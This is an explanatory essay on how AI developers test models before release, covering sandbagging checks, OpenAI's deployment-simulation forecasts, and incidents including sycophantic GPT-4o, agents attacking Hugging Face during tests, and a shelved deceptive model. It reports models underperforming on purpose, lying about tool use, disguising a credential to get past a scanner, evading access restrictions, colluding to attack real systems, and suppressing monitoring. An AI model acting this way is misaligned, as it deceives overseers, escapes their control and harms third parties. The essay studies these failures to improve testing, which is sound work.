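A model that recognises a capability test might do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says a model might do this because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to hide an ability.

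Testers can look for sandbagging by giving a model the same questions in two settings and attaching a consequence to a high score in only one. For example, the instructions in that setting might state that a high score in chemistry will lead to restrictions. If accuracy repeatedly falls only in that setting, the model can evidently do better. But a model that underperforms in both settings would pass this check.

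Fine-tuning can provide stronger evidence, because training on a small number of correct answers may bring out an ability the model already has, even if there are too few examples to teach it from scratch. A large jump in the score therefore suggests that the earlier test missed something. It doesn't establish why, since poor instructions in the earlier test can lead to the same jump. The cause may matter less than the corrected score when deciding whether to release the model, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust it, and for that the developer also needs the comparison between settings.

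### Tests that guide training

Developers often run the same tests on many versions of a model during training and use the results to decide what to change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* criticises this practice in a discussion of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. If a developer keeps training until a version passes most of the tests and then releases it, the released model will pass most of them whether training removed the underlying problem or only its symptoms in those tests.

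The developer therefore needs new tests at the end. These have to differ from the earlier ones in more than wording, because a model may learn to recognise a whole style of test, such as one set in an invented company with suspiciously convenient evidence in its files.

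## Replaying real conversations to forecast behaviour

A developer that already runs a popular chatbot has many inputs that don't look like tests, because real users wrote them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with newer models to forecast how often each would misbehave after release. They call this method deployment simulation. Once a model is released, they can compare the forecast with its actual behaviour.

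### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to release model X while people are still using model Y. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and delete the rest, including Y's reply.

Model X then writes only the next reply, and the earlier answers are still Y's. If a user had asked Y for a recipe and then for the quantities in grams, X would see the whole exchange and convert the quantities in Y's recipe. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

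Next, an automated audit searches X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list and fix a set of grading instructions for each category. Another model applies these instructions, and the share of replies that it flags in category c is the forecast:

r_c(X → Y) ≈ r_c(X)

The left side is the rate at which X shows the behaviour when it replies to prefixes from Y's conversations, and the right side is the rate in X's own conversations after release.

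If OpenAI releases X, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations. They check whether the audit missed an important category, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was. A close match shows that the forecast predicted the grader's verdicts, but those verdicts may be wrong. If the grader misses half of all lies, the forecast and measured rates of lying will both be half the true rate and will still agree.

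### Four releases and 20 categories

Williams and colleagues studied the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so they had three model changes to forecast. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The main results describe ordinary chat, because the researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the coding agent Codex and from outside software.

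Eleven of the 20 categories were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. For the deception categories, the grader also read the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought).

The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first used OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which covered nine categories and consisted of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers converted the test scores into predicted rates by fitting a line to the scores and real rates of the three earlier models, which is very little data. The second method assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

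They measured most errors as a factor:

error = max(predicted rate / actual rate, actual rate / predicted rate)

An error of 2 means that the forecast was either twice or half the actual rate.

### Predicting large changes

The nine categories and three changes of model gave 27 cases in which both the simulation and Challenging Prompts could predict whether the rate would rise or fall. In 13 of these, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

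Extremism accounts for three of the five large changes that only the simulation got right. None of the models gave an extremist answer on Challenging Prompts, so the test could not show a rise or a fall, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. Replaying ordinary traffic did reveal changes that Challenging Prompts could not, but its advantage was smaller in the other categories than overall.

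Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of all four, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted two. The researchers forecast the other nine when the models were already in use.

Predicted rates also correlated with actual rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 turns would be about 15 or 7.

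The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty over 100 times as often as it mentioned being evaluated. Anyone who knew which behaviours were common in the previous model could have made forecasts with a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast.

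### The assumption that nothing changes

These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
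| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But fabricated facts became more common, when the simulation had predicted they would become half as common. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it happened 21 times as often as predicted.

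To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues used a score that measures how surprising the real results were under each forecast:

score = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the predicted rate and K is the number of flagged turns among N. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

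This score gives common behaviours more weight, so a few categories largely determined the result. The bad forecast for fabricated facts worsened the simulation's score by more than its entire deficit, and the good forecast for lying about tools improved it by nearly as much. The simulation may therefore still be useful, but the test provides no evidence that it is better overall than copying the previous model's rates.

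Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that mattered most, where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the assumption of no change in 8 of 11 of these categories, compared with 3 of 9 where the rate changed less. They attribute this partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which does the most harm when the true change is small. But selecting categories because their rates changed puts the assumption of no change at a disadvantage. A developer also can't identify these categories before release, when a large predicted change may be either real or an error in the simulation.

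### What the researchers knew when they made the forecasts

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers recorded them publicly in advance. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. Nobody could have adjusted the second set to fit those results, but OpenAI didn't have that set when it released the model.

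After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse. These are the p-values at each stage:

| Forecasts | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
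|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. The p-value for the final comparison with Challenging Prompts is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory, because the corrections came after the team had seen the results.

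### Finding a behaviour that nobody has listed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the study. Their automated audit found it when they later simulated that release, so OpenAI could have discovered the problem earlier. However, the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and it was relatively common. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

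For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new type of misbehaviour. They calculated that this would rule out new types that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 examples, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the audit finds every new behaviour with at least ten examples, and one retrospective success is weak evidence that it does.

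A replay also ends with the new model's reply, so there is no user response to examine. In real conversations, user responses can reveal unknown misbehaviour, and *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to find it this way.

### An unrealistic simulation or different users

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people talk to the new model differently. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

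forecast / actual = (forecast / self-replay) × (self-replay / actual)

Self-replay is the rate of a behaviour when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own traffic. The first ratio measures the effect of using prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations instead. The second ratio would be 1, apart from sampling error, if the simulation were perfectly realistic. If one ratio is 2 and the other is one-half, the errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect, so a good match alone doesn't show that the simulation is realistic.

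Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from an unrealistic simulation. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this problem.

This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same chatbot, so people probably used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work as well after a major change in what a model can do.

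For the typical category, rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest differences were between models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a deployment. The study drew its prefixes from long periods, but the researchers now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts.

### Whether models recognise a replay

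Replays should make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking separate copies of the model whether each conversation came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the original model's chain of thought for signs of "metagaming", which means reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model.

| Source | Classified as an evaluation | Metagaming |
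|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 29.06% |

In each of the study's ordinary evaluations, the model classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of conversations as tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py made many of the tests easy to recognise. The real conversations that it wrongly classified as tests were mostly homework or users trying out the model.

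Replays therefore contain far fewer of the clues that reveal an ordinary test, and may even contain fewer than real use. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggested that models start to think about evaluation when something unexpected happens, such as a tool failing, and that this explains why they do so slightly less often in simulation.

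A model might still be able to tell a replay from a real conversation, despite the similar percentages. The copies judged each conversation separately and never had to pick the replay from a pair. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own past conversations. In a real forecast, the new model sees its predecessor's replies, and a difference in style could be a clue that this comparison doesn't test.

### Replaying an agent's work

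Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and the results of earlier commands. A file may have changed since the original session, and an agent tested with access to the real systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, such as deleting data or leaking secrets.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, as in the automated audits described earlier. They tested this by having GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4.

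The simulator could look at the original session and copy the result if the agent repeated a command. It also had a database of past tool results, read-only access to network services, and a container with the code as it was during that session, where it could safely run commands. The original session helped the simulator reproduce unexpected failures, which matter because they often lead to misbehaviour.

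A judge, GPT-5.4, then saw the real and simulated versions of a turn in random order and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version in 11.6 per cent of cases when the simulator had none of this help, and in 49.5 per cent when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would be wrong in 50 per cent of cases.

This is weaker evidence if the judge is poor, since a poor judge would guess even if the simulation had obvious flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a later test in which GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated version in 42 per cent of cases. Even a realistic session could have the wrong rate of misbehaviour. The more direct evidence is that when GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality.

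The original session is least useful when the new agent takes a very different path. For example, an agent that starts trying to get around a security control may run commands that don't appear in the original session, so the simulator has to guess the results. The sample was also limited to sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI was already using the method when the study came out. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the method "still experimental" and warns of significant biases in some estimates. The method's forecasts are more accountable than other tests because they can be compared with real use after release. But by July, when GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not make that comparison fairly for GPT-5.5.

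The July system card reports how realistic the new simulation was. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. To reduce the effect of any remaining bias, OpenAI compared simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated GPT-5.5 instead of real GPT-5.5 traffic. If the simulation doubles both models' rates, for example, their ratio is still correct.

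This comparison predicted about 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content and about 30 per cent fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI treated a change as significant if its p-value was below 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, about two would count as significant by chance.

The more worrying forecast, for coding agents, was that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them and ran a destructive clean-up on three others. The match between the forecast and the monitoring results is good evidence for the method,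 although some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol rather than its predecessor.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also found Astra's chain of thought substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI's misalignment graders rely on the chain of thought, so some of the fall in flags could be due to the graders missing more misbehaviour.

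### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations, but anyone can download WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

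Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a larger comparison with five models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that hiding it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). This makes sense, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

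In that comparison, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95 per cent of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. This is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but if the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the actual rate could easily be 2 or 50. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the conversations were older than the behaviour. For the six categories most closely related to agents, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

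Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four laboratories. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, the automated audit described earlier, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. They suggest that WildChat may capture a general safety tendency, or that common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty may largely determine both sets of scores. Either way, the agreement doesn't show that WildChat can forecast rates for models from companies other than OpenAI. That would require a comparison with those companies' private traffic, and the published comparisons cover only OpenAI's models.

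The same obstacle makes the main study hard for others to replicate. No independent replication seems to have appeared since June 2026, and press coverage has mostly repeated OpenAI's results. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, for example, reports the 92 per cent accuracy on large changes but not that the method failed to beat the assumption of no change. Another large developer could run the method on its own traffic and publish the errors.

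### New tools, new uses and rare events

A replay can only test a model in situations that users of an earlier model have already created. If a new feature accounts for a share w of turns after release, the actual rate is

actual rate = (1 − w) · r₁ + w · r₂

where r₁ is the rate in familiar uses and r₂ is the rate in the new one. Suppose a replay correctly predicts 10 bad replies per 100,000 turns in familiar uses. If a new tool accounts for 5 per cent of turns and leads to 400 bad replies per 100,000, the overall rate will be 29.5, almost three times the forecast. Using more old conversations would not reduce this error, because none of them involves the new tool.

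People may give a more capable model longer or riskier tasks. A replay of a single reply can't show how a user and the new model would influence each other over a long conversation.

Replaying conversations can't reliably detect very rare failures, even if the users stay the same. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. Even if a million independent replays showed no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, by the rule of three at 95 per cent confidence.

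Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, much as Angell and colleagues did with an unsafe version of a model. This could reduce the work needed to measure rare failures in familiar situations. For failures that depend on a new tool, developers would still need to build tests around it before users have it.

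## What pre-release tests have caught and missed

Testing failed to prevent two problems described earlier, the business training that contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 and calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Developers have described several other cases in enough detail to show where the mistake was. Sometimes no test covered the behaviour, or the test was too unlike real use. In other cases, people misread a result, or saw a warning and went ahead anyway.

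### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release:

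| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and personality | generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | users seemed to like it |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users and high-stakes questions | no measure of sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The expert testers didn't name it either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was favouring the automated tests and the A/B test over the human testers' judgment. But the lack of a sycophancy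 test was an earlier problem, and it left the testers' warning vague and easy to dismiss.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this update. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks pushed the model towards agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of rating, along with other measures. A model trained on these ratings will probably score well on them, so the good result was weak evidence that the change was harmless.

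Someone reading the list of training changes might have suspected that the new reward would cause the problem. But OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A reader of the list would have had to guess how strong that combined effect would be.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday saw problems in the model's behaviour. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy checks to its release tests and committed to blocking releases over such problems, even when the only evidence is people's judgement.

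### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, before any customer had access, staff saw failures that the existing tests had not revealed.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark came with instructions to post them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it disguised the credential and stated in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

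These tests were unrealistically short. A model that breaks a rule only after an hour of failed attempts will pass any test that stops after ten minutes. OpenAI's controls had a similar weakness because they judged each action separately, and each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. The company reports that the model also behaved more safely in use when it improved on these tests. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them. A new monitor follows the whole task and can pause it.

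To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out. OpenAI gives no figures for this check, and it designed the safeguards with these same incidents in mind. Several weeks of renewed internal use provide better evidence, because OpenAI noticed no serious evasion in that time.

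### Tests that did harm

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published that account, it discovered that agents in its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents read the messages, called the plan unethical in their reasoning and declined to join.

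OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this activity to tasks that may have had no solution. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

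Both investigations found that the agents attacked a real company to pass a test, but they differ somewhat on why. OpenAI says a primary reason was to find solutions online, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, could examine only the dates OpenAI set, and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts.

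To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards that protect its customers. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. The incident is therefore better evidence of what the models may do when a developer, or someone with stolen weights, runs them without those protections than of how they would treat a ChatGPT user.

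OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI studied the incident while improving its monitoring.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board of this kind and reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its wider significance and let the tests resume after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. The evidence already existed but had not reached the people who could stop the runs, so another kind of test would not have fixed this.

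OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. It found that six of 141,006 runs had been involved in three incidents affecting real organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is about one run in 23,500, but the figure depends on how many runs could reach real systems by mistake, so it isn't a general rate of misbehaviour.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* explains that the models' task, in a fictional scenario, was to break into another machine on the network and find a hidden piece of information. A faulty set-up allowed some of them to reach the internet. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognising that the system was real, whereas an internal research model stopped. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious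 software package that 15 real systems downloaded. Anthropic ran the tests without the filters and monitoring it uses for released models, although the tested models still had their safety training.

Both companies were testing for dangerous abilities, and both relied on the test environment to contain them. A developer who expects a model to be good at breaking into systems should also expect it to try to break out of the test environment, so someone needs to attack that environment first and monitor the runs live. The tasks matter too. OpenAI now trains models with graders that reward them for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Its staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model such as GPT-6 Astra must pass before staff can use it.

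Stricter isolation limits what tests can reveal, because developers can't observe how an agent would use the internet if it has no access. They can simulate the internet, as in the agent replays described earlier, but a very capable agent may notice the difference.

### Releases that tests delayed or stopped

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because its tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Slowing a release without proof of danger is sensible when a low score may only reflect poor elicitation. OpenAI later confirmed the critical rating and released the model with its strongest cyber abilities restricted to a small group.

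In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because internal testing found that the model was not reliable enough at staying within the limits of its task or at telling users what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters report in the Business Times. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

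The same model was less likely to leave a task unfinished, so a developer that measured only completed tasks would have seen an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it is hard to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the problem and build later models on the same base. The problem could return in those models if training only hides it.

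The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of a developer testing for the right behaviours and acting on the results. But without the failure rates and the threshold, outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. Because the model was never released, they also can't check the test results against its behaviour with users, which is how the tests of GPT-4o were found to be wrong.

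### What later reviews found

OpenAI kept finding old incidents through the autumn. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's public list had 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover most of them until months later. In one, an unreleased model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader marked some of the responses from this task as correct, so someone who saw only the scores would have counted those runs as successes. In another incident, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI was using as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

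On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

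Nobody seems to have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack Hugging Face, but the developer had good reason to expect another escape because it had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May. That was enough to justify stopping the tests, even without knowing where the agents would go next.

### Release as a continuing test

OpenAI concludes from the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It recommends giving a new model to a few people first, monitoring it, and widening access only after fixing the problems. This worked for the long-running model, because staff found the failures while few people had access. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

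A rare failure may not appear when a small group tries a model for a few days, and if it does, someone still has to notice it. OpenAI also ran a small trial of the GPT-4o update with real users, and the update passed because OpenAI was looking at whether those users liked the model.

Monitoring can also fail. As Bonta notes, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A developer that relies on a monitor after release therefore has to test it against the model it will monitor.

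The main objection is that users bear the risk of whatever the tests missed. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. People who were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had no way to know its behaviour had changed. Restoring the old version could not undo what they had already done on its advice. Third parties such as Hugging Face have even less say, since they may not use the model at all.

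OpenAI's leaders have also argued more broadly that society becomes safer when many people have access to AI and can help build defences against its failures. Altman and Pachocki compare this to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The comparison partly supports the objection, because many people died on the roads before those measures existed. They are also arguing for wide access, whereas a staged release protects people by limiting access until the developer knows more.

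Staged release works best for failures that are fairly common, easy to notice and reversible. Published weights are the hardest case. When OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025, Altman wrote that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports. A developer could offer the model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. That trial would reveal ordinary failures, but not what people could do after fine-tuning away the safeguards.

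Smaller releases can be irreversible too. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running model had posted on GitHub, but other people had already seen them and used the method in their own entries.

### Why the public record is lopsided

These cases don't show how often testing works, because problems that tests miss are more likely to become public than problems they catch. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. When a test catches a problem, the developer can fix it and say nothing. Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public through a newspaper report, which OpenAI confirmed the same day.

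Public reports can make tests seem much less effective than they are. Suppose 100 models have serious problems and tests catch 90 of them. If the public hears about nine of the ten misses but only five of the catches, it will conclude from those 14 cases that tests catch 36 per cent of problems, when the true figure is 90 per cent.

Undiscovered misses distort the record in the other direction, because the tests involved look uneventful. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found it in July only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

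OpenAI has tried to report incidents more systematically. Under a framework it announced in September 2026, an incident can qualify for disclosure even if it harmed no one, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). But OpenAI warns that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company's own staff also decide which reports to publish.

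OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents in mid-October, but California alleges that the company told the state about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The two counts may use different definitions.

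Estimating how reliable the tests are would require a record of every serious warning, the developer's response and what happened afterwards. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the findings, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its internal models and systems. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Evaluators with this access could count the problems that tests caught as well as those they missed, provided OpenAI lets them publish both.

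## The evidence a developer needs before release

A developer that calls a model safe enough to release may be making several claims at once, and evidence for one can be useless for another. Most of these claims take one of four forms:

| Claim | Main evidence | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do X, even when skilled people try to make it | capability tests with the best available prompts, tools and fine-tuning | an untried method might bring the ability out |
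| The model rarely does Y in ordinary use | replies to a representative sample of real inputs | people may use the new model differently |
| Safeguards stop users from getting Z | repeated attacks on the complete product | attackers may find a new method |
| Someone would notice a failure and contain it | planted failures, replays of past incidents and timed drills | the next failure may look different |

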